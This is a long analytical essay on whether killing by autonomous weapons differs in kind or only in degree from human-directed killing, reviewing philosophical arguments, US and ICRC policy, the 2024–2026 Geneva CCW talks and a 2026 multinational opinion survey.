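In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection that better engineering could never remove, and that would apply to weapons but not to driverless cars. They offered two arguments. A blog post, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), sets out the one about moral judgment as follows:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if people can reduce that judgment to a complete set of rules.
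2. Nobody can reduce moral judgment to rules.
3. A machine therefore can't exercise moral judgment.

Step 2 has support from the philosopher John McDowell, who followed Aristotle in holding that generalizations about how to behave are true only for the most part. However subtle a code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases, such as that of the bus that broke down beside the launcher.

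Step 1 is the weak step. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that engineers can have a program infer its own principles from many sample cases, without anyone writing them down. Today's language models learn from examples in roughly this way. The difficulty of codifying morality therefore no longer shows that a program can't make moral judgments, though learning from examples doesn't prove that it does.

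A machine without moral judgment might do less harm than a person who has it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that soldiers make mistakes of fact, such as taking a camera for a gun, and mistakes of execution, such as reacting too late. A machine might make far fewer of both. In a hypothetical case from Philosophical Disquisitions, a soldier with sound judgment selects a wrong target 20 percent of the time and a machine with no judgment does so 5 percent of the time, so anyone who prefers the soldier has to justify 15 more wrong attacks in every 100.

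Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's other argument is meant to hold despite this comparison. They argue that even a machine that always picked the right target would not be acting for the right reasons. To act for a reason, an agent probably needs beliefs and desires, and perhaps consciousness. Thinkers in the just war tradition, which dates back to Augustine, have long cared about what soldiers intend when they kill. The three philosophers compare the weapon to a sociopathic soldier who can't appreciate moral reasons. Armies can't screen out every such person, but the philosophers think it would be worse for a state to send sociopaths to war as a matter of policy.

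Suppose, though, that the officer in version 1 hates the rocket crew's ethnic group and is glad of an excuse to kill three of its members. The launcher is about to fire again, the road is clear, and a decent officer would have given the same order. Most people would think badly of her, but few would say she should have let the launcher fire. She probably did not wrong the crew, since they would have died at the same moment under a better officer. If her bad reasons don't make the killing wrong, it is hard to see why a machine's lack of reasons would.

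A defender could answer that motives still matter, since an army would act wrongly by deliberately recruiting people like her, even if they all obeyed the law. That is plausible, but it gives the army a reason to prefer machines to her. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins concede the point in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, although two of them had helped devise the original argument. A weapon that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either, so if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favor replacing them. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) defends the stronger claim that a weapon incapable of acting for wrong reasons is morally preferable to ordinary troops who are likely, but not certain, to act for the right ones. On this view, only ideal troops would be better. In *Autonomous weapon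 systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024), James Simpson also rejects the original argument as unsound.

Michael Robillard, who denies that today's weapons are agents, would answer critics that if a weapon only carries out conditional orders that people wrote, the reasons for an attack are those people's, not the weapon's. Skerker and colleagues reply that soldiers have a moral relationship with the enemies who use weapons against them but not with the weapons' designers. Otherwise an army could permissibly kill a retired engineer because of an aircraft she helped to design 30 years earlier.

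That may be right about designers, but an officer still launches the weapon, and in version 4 her reasons are as good as those of the officer in version 1. The argument therefore first applies to version 5, where the system might choose a type of target that no person had any reason to attack.

A critic could insist that the weapon in version 4 needs reasons of its own, but then the CAPTOR mine and the Harpy needed them too. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept a similarly odd consequence. On their view, a landmine that recognized soldiers and spared children would be open to a serious objection, because it would be choosing its victims without the right reasons. The objection would not apply to an ordinary landmine, which kills whoever steps on it. The lives the smarter mine spared could still outweigh the objection.

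### Respect and public revulsion

Robert Sparrow thinks the wrong concerns the relationship between the killer and the person killed. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that whatever we intentionally do to a person, even in war, must be "aimed at him as a subject." A soldier who asks whether the man in his sights is a fighter or a civilian is acknowledging that the man might have a right not to be attacked. The argument that Sparrow builds on this can be put in four steps:

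1. Killing in war is permissible only if the killer stands in a relationship of respect to the person killed.
2. Only a moral agent can stand in that relationship.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, the weapon does the killing, and it isn't a moral agent.
4. Such a killing is therefore impermissible, however accurate the weapon is.

Sparrow himself doubts step 3. It is at least as natural to say that the officer kills the crew and that the robot is her tool. She doesn't know whom it will kill, but a missile officer who fires at coordinates 1,000 kilometers away probably doesn't know either, and a mine kills anyone who sets it off. If people who use missiles and mines can respect those they kill, so can she. Sparrow does point out that the more advocates of these weapons praise a machine's ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that the machine merely transmits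 its user's intentions. But he accepts that at least some of the weapons under development have no agency.

The weapon in version 4 seems to be one of those. The strong argument requires a machine with enough agency to come between the officer and the killing, but not enough to be a moral agent itself. Of the five versions, only the system in version 5 might fit.

Sparrow therefore falls back on an argument from convention. Conventions partly determine what counts as respect, which is why a man takes off his hat in a church and covers his head in a synagogue. Sparrow's own example is the mutilation of corpses, which causes the dead no suffering but is a war crime because it expresses contempt for them. He thinks most people already see sending a robot to kill someone as treating that person like vermin. If so, an army that does it shows disrespect, whatever the officer who launches the robot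 feels. Sparrow admits this is a weaker foundation than critics of the weapons might like, but he considers it strong enough to justify a treaty banning the weapons.

Public revulsion isn't always a good guide. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, warns against relying on a "Yuck factor," because people recoil from harmless things and feel nothing about serious wrongs. Revulsion also has to be about respect to count as evidence of a distinct wrong. Someone who hates killer robots because she expects them to shoot the wrong people is making a prediction about accuracy, and a better classifier might change her mind. Her objection differs from the objection to mutilating corpses, which no improvement in technique would remove.

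Skerker and colleagues add that other weapons with a reputation for being evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering. An autonomous drone needn't do so, since it can fire the same missile as a piloted helicopter. Sparrow replies that an officer who launches an autonomous drone doesn't fire the missile herself. The drone is therefore the means she uses to kill, and using it may express something that firing a missile doesn't.

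Purves and Jenkins also argue that autonomous weapons could be more respectful than conventional ones. Nagel wanted armies to attack the enemy's military capacity rather than the ordinary lives of its people, and a weapon that never hit a civilian would fully meet that demand. Sparrow rightly answers that sparing civilians doesn't settle whether the army respects the soldiers it kills, since respecting one group doesn't entail respecting another.

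Unlike most arguments for a difference of kind, the argument from convention can apply to version 4 without applying to older weapons. If people never regarded the CAPTOR as an insult to submarine crews, then on this account it wasn't one. But the argument has this advantage because it makes the wrong depend on public attitudes. The difference would be real only while those attitudes lasted. If people got used to killer robots, as they got used to bombers, or were persuaded by advertising to accept them, the wrong would disappear, although nothing would have changed for the people being killed.

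### Dignity and the mortar shell

Critics often express the objection in terms of dignity instead, which is supposed to depend less on opinion. Leveringhaus doubts that this helps. He distinguishes a person's decision to send a weapon against enemy soldiers, which he calls a macro-choice, from the weapon's selection of one soldier rather than another, which he calls a micro-choice. If the problem is dignity, the violation must lie in the micro-choice.

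Leveringhaus compares this with a soldier who fires a mortar shell toward enemy positions. The shell may kill several people, one or none. There may be no reason why a particular man died except that he was a combatant who happened to be near where it landed. Most people don't think the shell violated his dignity, and Leveringhaus sees no reason to judge the machine's selection differently.

The man with the mortar at least understands what it is to be alive and to die. Leveringhaus answers with the example of NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, in which pilots flew at 15,000 feet, released bombs at the coordinates they were given, and went home without seeing their targets. He finds it hard to imagine that the value of human life was foremost in their minds. This reply isn't decisive, because a critic could hold that the pilots' ability to think about that value, which a targeting program lacks,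 matters even when nobody uses it.

Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, made the related objection that people facing such a weapon have no way "of appealing to the humanity of the enemy," even in vain. But the people under the mortar shell and the bombs had no way to appeal either. His objection has more force when a machine replaces an infantryman, who might have heard someone beg, than when it replaces a howitzer. The launcher's crew lose very little, because even in version 1 they die without meeting anyone they could appeal to.

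Leveringhaus concludes that either all of these accepted ways of killing threaten human dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of them does. He overlooks that they might threaten it to different extents. Someone could coherently think that a mortar is bad, a high-altitude bomber worse, and an autonomous weapon worse again, but that would be a difference of degree.

### A contract between enemies

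Skerker and colleagues offer an account on which the ability to understand a killing matters even when the killer doesn't use it. They begin with the question of why soldiers may kill one another at all. Their answer is that enemies have an implicit contract, and that using an autonomous weapon breaks it:

1. By taking on the role, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war.
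2. People can give up a right like this only to someone who can bear duties, which requires understanding the value of human life.
3. A machine can't bear duties.
4. Soldiers therefore haven't given up this right to machines, and an enemy officer can't pass her own permission on to one.
5. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon to kill soldiers violates their rights, even though she could permissibly have shot them herself.

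Step 1 relies on a comparison with the police. People in a just state permit officers who follow the rules to arrest them, because otherwise the police couldn't protect anyone. Tourists give the same permission to the police in countries they visit. In war, both armies are supposed to be protecting their own people, and no authority has the power to rule on which side's cause is just. Skerker and colleagues conclude that soldiers on both sides must have the same permission to attack. The contract is a model of what it means to be a soldier, not a document anyone signs, and they apply it mainly to volunteers.

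They defend step 3 by describing how people come to value the lives of others. A person learns that she will die, cares about her own projects, and realizes that other people's lives matter to them in the same way. A machine can't begin there, because it "cannot fear death nor savor life." On this view, a person and a machine could make the same calculation about civilian casualties and carry out the same attack without performing the same action. No one in the debate has claimed a difference in kind more clearly.

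Skerker and colleagues don't think long-range weapons guided by people break the contract too, even though the attacker often knows nothing about the people he kills. A missile officer on a submarine decides to attack, and he can grapple with the gravity of that decision even if he chooses not to. The missile doesn't select anyone, so the argument puts the moral boundary where Scharre put it, between weapons that people aim at a particular target and weapons that choose their own.

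Step 4 has a parallel in accounting. A client may let her accountant see her financial records, but he can't send them to another firm without asking her. Similarly, a business executive can't hand a negotiation over to his seven-year-old daughter. But the accountant can put the client's figures into a spreadsheet without asking, because the spreadsheet is a tool. The two sides dispute whether an autonomous weapon is more like the other firm or the spreadsheet.

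Skerker and colleagues discuss this objection as a dilemma. If the weapon is unsophisticated, it is only a means by which a person kills, so nobody has handed the killing over to it. If it is sophisticated enough to follow the moral rules of war, perhaps it is a moral agent, and soldiers could give up their right to it after all. They accept the first half but reject the second, because a machine with no moral understanding could follow the rules better than people do by making fewer mistakes of fact and timing.

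This concession probably exempts version 4 as described, because its weapon does little more than match shapes. Now suppose engineers improve the weapon so that it detects raised hands, identifies the wounded and holds fire when a bus stops nearby. It is now less like a tool and more like something to which the officer has handed over the killing. On this account, the crew could gain a complaint against her that they didn't have before. It would be very strange if making the weapon more careful with these three men made it wrong to use it against them.

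The contract has other awkward results. Skerker and colleagues accept that it would forbid an army from deploying trained dogs, children or sadistic sociopaths. Real armies contain a few sociopaths. If one of them shot an enemy soldier in an otherwise lawful firefight, few people would say that he had violated the soldier's rights in a way that another shooter would not have. Skerker and colleagues also admit that a missing permission doesn't fully explain the horror many people feel at killer robots. Terrorists have no permission to kill soldiers either, but the thought of them arouses a different emotion. One of the three co-authors doesn't find death by robot any worse than death by terrorist.

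The philosopher Linda Eggert has described the general problem behind this argument, which is that people decide whether harming someone is permissible by considering rights and duties, and artificial agents have neither. In version 4, an officer with duties has decided what the weapon may attack, so the usual questions still apply to that officer. They are much harder to apply in version 5, where a commander has duties but may have made no decision about attacking anything like the crew's truck.

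### Someone who could refuse

Leveringhaus rejects the objections from dignity, but he thinks something is lost when a machine makes the final selection. He values a person's ability to refuse an order to kill, and he calls his view the Argument from Human Agency. Soldiers have often declined to fire at the enemy out of pity or mercy, even under orders. An autonomous weapon attacks once it has found its target, so taking people away from the point of attack makes it impossible for anyone to change their mind.

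The crew have no right to mercy, so Leveringhaus doesn't claim that the weapon wrongs them. He appeals to the ordinary view that killing someone is rarely desirable even when it is permissible. In version 1, the officer might see three exhausted men asleep under their truck and decide to wait for them to leave before destroying it. In version 4, if she has no link to the weapon, nobody can make that choice.

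This argument first applies to version 4, or to version 3 if the officer isn't really free to refuse. By his own account, B., the Israeli officer who approved Lavender's targets, had little of the agency that Leveringhaus wants to protect. The argument also counts against some accepted weapons, such as the CAPTOR, because nobody had to decide whether to spare the crew of an approaching submarine. Leveringhaus allows that modern technology has already made it difficult to reconsider a decision to kill, and that many established weapons may be more problematic than people assume. But a bomber pilot still has to decide to release the bomb over a particular target.

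Of the arguments considered so far, this one comes closest to identifying a difference of kind in version 4. No one there has any chance to spare the crew, which is a reason against the killing that doesn't apply to version 1. But it is a modest reason. Leveringhaus says that saving enough lives could outweigh it, and that it only raises the standard an army must meet to justify using the weapon. Like the argument about motives, it also invites an opposing argument, because an officer who is free to spare soldiers she may lawfully kill is also free to kill prisoners she must spare.

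How much opportunity for mercy is lost depends on what people could have seen. An officer who shells a patch of woods can't see the men under the trees, so she can refuse to give the order, but not because of anything about them. Replacing her artillery with a searching weapon therefore removes very little opportunity for mercy, much less than replacing a patrol that would have met the crew face to face.

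Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, goes further than Leveringhaus and treats human judgment as a requirement. He compares killing in war with the work of a court. Lawmakers can't foresee every case, so the people who apply a law must be able to ask whether it fits the circumstances. As Skerker and colleagues explain his view, the right to due process is essentially a right to question the rules and to appeal to human understanding. Asaro concludes that no machine should decide to kill, even if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. In his view, an army that has a machine better at telling civilians from soldiers should use it to advise a soldier.

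Asaro would not accept a nominal approval either. He thinks a badly trained person who quickly confirms targets from a list may be no better than an automaton. His objection therefore begins at version 3, when the officer has only a label and 20 seconds.

The comparison with a court works well when an army has to decide whether a particular man is a fighter. Each person on Lavender's list might have had an innocent explanation for his phone records, and nobody was there to consider it. The comparison works badly for the rocket crew, because a court hears from people before punishing them for what they have done, while armies attack soldiers because of their role and have never given them a hearing. If the crew are entitled to due process, the officer in version 1 also denies it to them.

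### When killing becomes a system

These arguments all focus on the moment when a weapon selects someone. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz 2023) locates the wrong in the organization around it. Neil Renic studies military ethics at the University of Copenhagen, and Elke Schwarz is the political theorist who doubts that people can keep meaningful control over AI weapons. They argue that autonomous weapons belong to a long history of systematic killing dominated by classification and calculation, and that such killing degrades both the victims and the killers.

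Some of Renic and Schwarz's examples come from wars fought without AI. During the Second Boer War, the British commander Herbert Kitchener organized sweeps of the countryside like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense and a former car executive, relied on counts of enemy dead, which rewarded soldiers for treating anyone in Vietnamese clothing as an enemy. They also discuss the Nazi camps, saying explicitly that autonomous weapons are not morally equivalent to genocide, but that extreme cases make the process easier to recognize elsewhere.

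Renic and Schwarz explain what happens to the killers by drawing on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three ways people lose their inhibitions against violence. Someone in authority approves the killing, the work becomes so routine that people attend to the details of their task and the moral question never comes up, and they stop thinking of the victims as human. Renic and Schwarz see all three in the American drone program. An intelligence source said that analysts eventually stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector." President Obama said the machinery had become too easy to use, and that he had to remind everyone that "this isn't target practice."

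Renic and Schwarz argue that AI would strengthen each of these effects. Operators defer to a program that seems more rational than they are, much as they would to a superior. Designers, trainers and operators each do a small part of the work, and none has to face the whole. The software turns a person into a pattern of data and calculates how well that pattern matches a category. Renic and Schwarz therefore think the offense to dignity lies in how the system selects its target, and that it is irrelevant that an autonomous drone and a piloted one carry the same missile.

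Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer who has criticized human-centered objections to autonomous weapons, writes that these weapons "do not 'decide' at all" and only carry out the targeting rules that people have programmed into them. Critics of the human-centered objections also complain that their opponents compare machines with an ideal soldier, thoughtful and compassionate, when real soldiers are often frightened, exhausted or furious.

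Renic and Schwarz consider it true but incomplete to say that these weapons only carry out human instructions. They point out that engineers train the systems as well as program them, that the systems do a good deal of calculation that nobody supervises, and that frequent updates make them difficult to verify. Renic and Schwarz also cite the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta, who argues that people who let a machine make all the critical decisions have delegated the judgment to it, whatever they call it.

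They accept much of the complaint about ideal soldiers. Rage and hatred do cause atrocities, and a machine has neither. But their best point is that many of the worst crimes in history were cold and well organized, and a weapon without emotions does nothing to prevent those. The reported Israeli limit on civilian deaths for each junior militant was a standing rule, and a calmer soldier would have applied it just as faithfully.

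The same examples make it hard to see systematic killing as a distinct wrong of machines, since people carried out Kitchener's sweeps and McNamara's body counts. Renic and Schwarz describe systematic violence as a spectrum from the unproblematic to the genocidal, and they see autonomous weapons as both continuing old processes and adding to them. Their objection could apply to version 1 if the officer had a weekly quota of launcher crews. It applies only weakly to a version 4 weapon that an officer sends out once to look for trucks in an empty desert, because she has had to plan the whole attack carefully, even though the weapon classifies the vehicles.

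Renic and Schwarz do make one claim that would amount to a difference of kind. They accept that people in war constantly fail to understand what they are doing or to stop when they should, but they say autonomous weapons "lack the very capacity" to do either. Once the version 4 weapon is out of contact, nothing involved in the attack can recognize a reason to spare the crew that the officer didn't foresee. This is close to what Leveringhaus says about refusal, but it was also true of every CAPTOR and of the mortar shell for the few seconds it was in the air.

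## Where rules and public opinion draw the line

People need to know when a rule applies in order to follow it, so those who write rules about weapons divide gradual scales into categories, as traffic laws do with speed. Most rules and proposals for autonomous weapons put their main line between versions 3 and 4, where the weapon begins to choose the individual target. If officials, diplomats and the public all saw a moral boundary there, their agreement would be some evidence that AI-run killing differs in kind. But they may have chosen that point because it is easy to define, or because weapons beyond it tend to be riskier.

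### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, tries to correct several myths about it in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He says it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and doesn't regulate research or prototypes. The words "human in the loop" don't appear in it, which he says was intentional.

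The directive draws the line at autonomous weapons, which it defines to include the weapon in version 4 but not a guided missile that hits what its operator selected. Both must pass the usual tests and legal reviews. Some autonomous weapons must also pass two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. The officials use a checklist based on existing requirements, such as showing that troops can use the weapon lawfully.

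Weapons that cross the line therefore face extra reviews rather than a ban. Nonlethal systems and those that protect bases and ships, such as the Phalanx gun in automatic mode, are exempt even from the reviews. These exemptions make sense if officials are worried about unfamiliar weapons in complicated places. But they would be hard to defend if it were wrong in itself for a machine to choose its target, because the Phalanx can choose an aircraft with a pilot in it.

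The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," which Horowitz explains as an informed human decision before the use of force. He imagines an air-to-air missile that uses AI to look for a target after launch and that nobody can overrule. He thinks people have still exercised judgment, because a commander authorized the attack and an operator fired the missile. In his view, the same is true of today's radar-guided missiles, and the only difference is a smarter seeker. This comparison understates the change if the new missile may attack any matching aircraft, rather than one the pilot has already identified as hostile.

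He expects people to oversee an autonomous tank much more closely, because it could meet so many different targets and situations. His rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to use responsibly where the battlefield is "cleaner." The American rule thus combines a category of weapons that need extra review with a scale on which the appropriate amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the setting.

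Horowitz wrote in May 2025 that the directive still governed American policy but that the Trump administration could revise or replace it. Deveraux proposed changes to it in January 2026, so it was apparently still in force then.

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review requires a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this requirement arguably makes sense because of the weapons' unique destructive power. If that is the reason, the strictest rule in American policy reflects a difference of degree, because killing one person by mistake is objectionable for the same reason as killing a million.

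### Weapons aimed at people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban some autonomous weapons outright. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contributed to talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. The paper supports a ban on using autonomous weapons if people can't anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It would also ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. Armies could use the remaining autonomous weapons only against targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

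That last restriction excludes objects that are military only because of how the enemy is using them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while. A weapon launched at the bus during that time may strike after it has gone back to carrying only civilians. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object between launch and strike. The line between the two kinds of object is clear enough to write into a treaty, but it is based on a difference in degree, because the risk is "significantly lower" for objects like tanks.

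The ICRC also defends the ban on targeting people largely on grounds of risk. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons wouldn't seriously endanger civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers. Police forces, armed groups and criminals might also acquire the weapons. Better recognition of raised hands would weaken part of this case, but not the concern about who might acquire them.

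The organization sometimes makes a more absolute demand, which no improvement in accuracy would satisfy. After talks in Geneva in November 2026, it said it had long urged states to ensure that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines," according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

But the proposed ban on targeting people doesn't fully match the principle. In version 4, the target profile describes a truck-mounted rocket launcher, which is military by nature, so the ICRC's rules could permit the strike if the officer could anticipate and limit its effects. Yet the weapon kills three people whom nobody chose individually. If a machine's choice of victim were wrong in itself, the crew would have the same complaint as a soldier on foot. The distinction between people and objects makes more sense as a way to reduce risk, because a machine can recognize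 a launcher much more reliably than it can tell a fighter from a civilian. Some risk remains even with objects, since the crew might climb down and surrender.

The two bans also focus on different parts of a strike. The ban on targeting people concerns what the weapon identifies as a target, while the ban on unpredictable weapons concerns what people know before launch. The second ban could therefore rule out a version 4 weapon that searches too large an area for too long, but allow the same weapon to make a short search.

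### The talks in Geneva

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met under the CCW to work out what international rules might contain. Their mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding (United Nations, 2025). One of the group's drafts, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if an operator sets the parameters of the target, so version 4 is included.

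The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that people use these weapons lawfully. Under it, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. They should also make sure that a system can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, and that people can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself. A careful officer could meet these conditions in version 4, but the commander in version 5 could not, because that system chooses the types of target itself. As with the American standard, "context-appropriate" allows the required amount of control to vary.

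The experts revised this wording before they adopted their final report on September 4, 2026. That day, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged them to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control." When the chair later presented the report, he or she described a requirement of "control and human judgment," according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The word order matters because a government could argue that limits programmed into a weapon count as control, even when no human exercises it.

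The chair also clarified when a person has selected a target. In another automatic UN transcript, he distinguishes a specific group of targets, such as a formation that military personnel have identified themselves, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. A weapon that chooses within a class is still autonomous. By this standard, the officer in version 4 hasn't selected the launcher by describing what launchers look like. This answers Gubrud's complaint that the Pentagon's definition doesn't specify how a person must select a target, but only for these talks.

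He added that the category depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. A drone that can choose its own targets would count as autonomous even on a mission where a pilot chooses every target. This makes sense for a regulator, who can test a drone's capabilities but may never find out who selected a particular truck. As a moral test, though, it would ignore whether the pilot or the drone chose the target, which is the difference critics consider important.

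States agreed on the report but disagreed about what it required, as United Nations transcripts of their statements show. Türkiye accepted it on the understanding that its references to control and human judgment didn't create new legal standards or require constant, direct human control at every phase. Russia wanted to leave the forms and methods of control to each state. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought major changes at the last minute and called for a protocol to "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down" but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiations on binding rules.

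Governments took up the report at a conference in Geneva that ended on November 21. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. According to a Reuters account in Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار*, about 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, arguing that existing law was sufficient. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so the opponents could block the proposal.

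The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that participants settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate." The conference president said the talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. Governments have therefore not agreed to ban any type of autonomous weapon.

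The number of states on each side is poor evidence about morality. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a call for negotiations, according to Anews. Many of them may believe that machine killing is wrong, but a state with little prospect of building these weapons also gives up little by supporting a ban. States that expect to rely on them have an interest in looser rules.

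### Limits set by a supplier

A company that sells AI to a military can also try to limit how it is used. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose language model Claude forms part of Maven, argued publicly over restrictions the company wanted on military uses of its systems. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) see this dispute as a sign of tension between civilian rules for AI and governments' demand to decide security policy for themselves.

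A supplier might refuse to support fully autonomous weapons because its model makes too many mistakes, or because it thinks a machine should never make the decision to kill. In either case, a government could reject the restriction without disagreeing about the morality of the weapons, if it believes that elected officials rather than a contractor should decide what is permissible.

Contract terms can also cover phases that the Geneva definition leaves out. A language model can help compile a list of targets without being part of a weapon, so a supplier could restrict its use in version 3 or even version 2.

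### A step or a slope in public opinion

In early 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 adults about military AI, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Ipsos recruited them from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1, not at all appropriate, to 7, completely appropriate. Three were lethal and three were not, and within each group the AI took over progressively more of the decision. The averages in the table weight every country equally.

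| Role of the AI | Nonlethal use | Average | Lethal use | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports later decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.27 | Identifies possible targets for future air strikes | 5.05 |
| Makes suggestions during combat | Recommends evacuation routes | 5.15 | Suggests options for attack | 4.92 |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.51 |

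Support for the lethal uses falls by 0.13 points when the AI moves from identifying targets to suggesting attacks, and by another 0.42 when it attacks without human intervention. For the nonlethal uses, letting the AI act by itself lowers support by less than 0.1 points. The large drop appears only when the AI kills without human intervention, so people are evidently not reacting to automation alone or to killing alone.

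The fall in support looks more like a sudden drop than a gradual decline, and in some countries this pattern is very clear. American support barely changes between identifying targets and suggesting attacks, from 4.85 to 4.83, and then falls to 4.31. Chinese support follows the same pattern, going from 5.41 to 5.40 to 4.98. Finland is the exception, with an almost even decline from 4.93 to 4.58 to 4.22.

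However, three points can't establish the shape of a curve, especially when the distances between them are unknown. The last two lethal uses differ in more than one way, since one is software that offers suggestions and the other is a system that destroys things. The survey also didn't ask about any uses between them. If Jungherr and colleagues had asked about an officer with 20 seconds to approve each attack, and one who could only call attacks off, the single large drop might have become several small ones.

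A small drop in the average rating can also hide a large drop among a few people. Suppose nine people in ten give the same rating to an AI that suggests attacks and one that carries them out, while the tenth rates the second four points lower. The average would fall by 0.4, close to the drop in the survey. In the actual survey, responses varied more for the autonomous system than for any other use in all nine countries.

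Even after the drop, most publics leaned toward acceptance. The United Kingdom was the only country where the average for the autonomous system was below the scale's midpoint of 4, at 3.89. This acceptance is surprising because the same respondents strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control (an average of 6.0 out of 7) and tended to agree that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable (5.4).

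Some of them may have endorsed a principle they don't apply consistently. Others may have thought that a commander who switches on a defensive system is still in control of it, which is roughly Deveraux's view. The wording probably also helped, since the question described a defensive system. Jungherr and colleagues expect a stronger connection between moral opposition and people's ratings if the question is about an offensive weapon.

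These averages may also somewhat overstate public acceptance, because people with stronger moral objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to leave all six uses unrated. In France, 28.5 percent of respondents said they couldn't assess any of the six, compared with 6.6 percent in China.

The survey contains better evidence that some people treat autonomous killing as a separate moral question. Opposition in principle had almost no association with support across all six uses, but it clearly predicted lower support for the system that kills without human intervention. If these respondents had simply disliked military AI in general, their opposition should have lowered their ratings for the other uses too. Yet even for the autonomous system, people's views of how much AI benefits society predicted support about four times as strongly as opposition in principle did. Public attitudes to these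 weapons may therefore change for reasons unrelated to war, as people get used to AI at work and at home.

Public opinion may have some legal relevance. The GGE on LAWS draft repeats an old principle that, where no treaty applies, civilians and combatants remain under the protection of the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience." But a survey in which eight of nine publics rated an autonomous weapon above the midpoint gives limited support to the claim that public conscience already forbids such weapons. It also gives little support to Sparrow's argument from revulsion, because respondents rated whether a use was appropriate, not whether it showed contempt for the people killed.

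### From a legal line to a moral one

If each of these rules marked the same moral boundary, they should all pick out the same weapons, but they don't.

| Rule or proposal | What counts | What follows | The launcher strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| American directive | Selecting and engaging targets after activation | Extra reviews, with exemptions | Applies to versions 4 and 5 |
| Experts' description in Geneva | Being able to identify, select and engage a target | Limits on lawful use | Applies to versions 4 and 5 |
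| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Effects that people can't anticipate and limit | Prohibition | Probably rules out version 5, and version 4 if the search is too long or wide |
| Ban on targeting people | A target profile that represents people | Prohibition | Doesn't rule out version 4 |

Rules can draw a sharp line where the moral change is gradual. Many countries let people vote at 18, even though political judgment develops gradually, because officials can check a date of birth much more easily than maturity. Similarly, engineers can find out whether a weapon selects its own targets, but an inspector would struggle to determine whether an officer knew enough about a road before launch.

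A rule can also leave out something morally important. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that the working description of autonomous weapons in the Geneva talks didn't cover decision-support systems, such as those Israel reportedly used in Gaza. A program like Lavender only recommends people as targets, so it falls outside the category no matter how little anyone checks its recommendations. If a strike crosses the moral line when nobody judges whether a particular man is a fighter, it can do so without involving an autonomous weapon.

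Diplomats had a practical reason to keep decision support out of the talks. SIPRI warns that including it could reopen the debate over the scope of the talks and set them back to the beginning. The talks are also held under the CCW, which deals mainly with the laws of war, and critics have long complained that this leaves too little room for ethics. Diplomats' silence about decision support or dignity therefore does not show that they considered these matters and found nothing wrong.

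The reasons people give for a rule are better evidence of whether the difference is one of degree or of kind than where the rule draws the line. If every weapon worked as intended and complied with the law, the American reviews would serve little purpose. Much of the Red Cross's case against targeting people would also weaken, but its appeal to keep life-and-death decisions away from machines would not. That appeal, like the respondents' opposition in principle, expresses the belief that there is a difference of kind. The belief still needs an argument, because many people can share a belief without a good reason for it.

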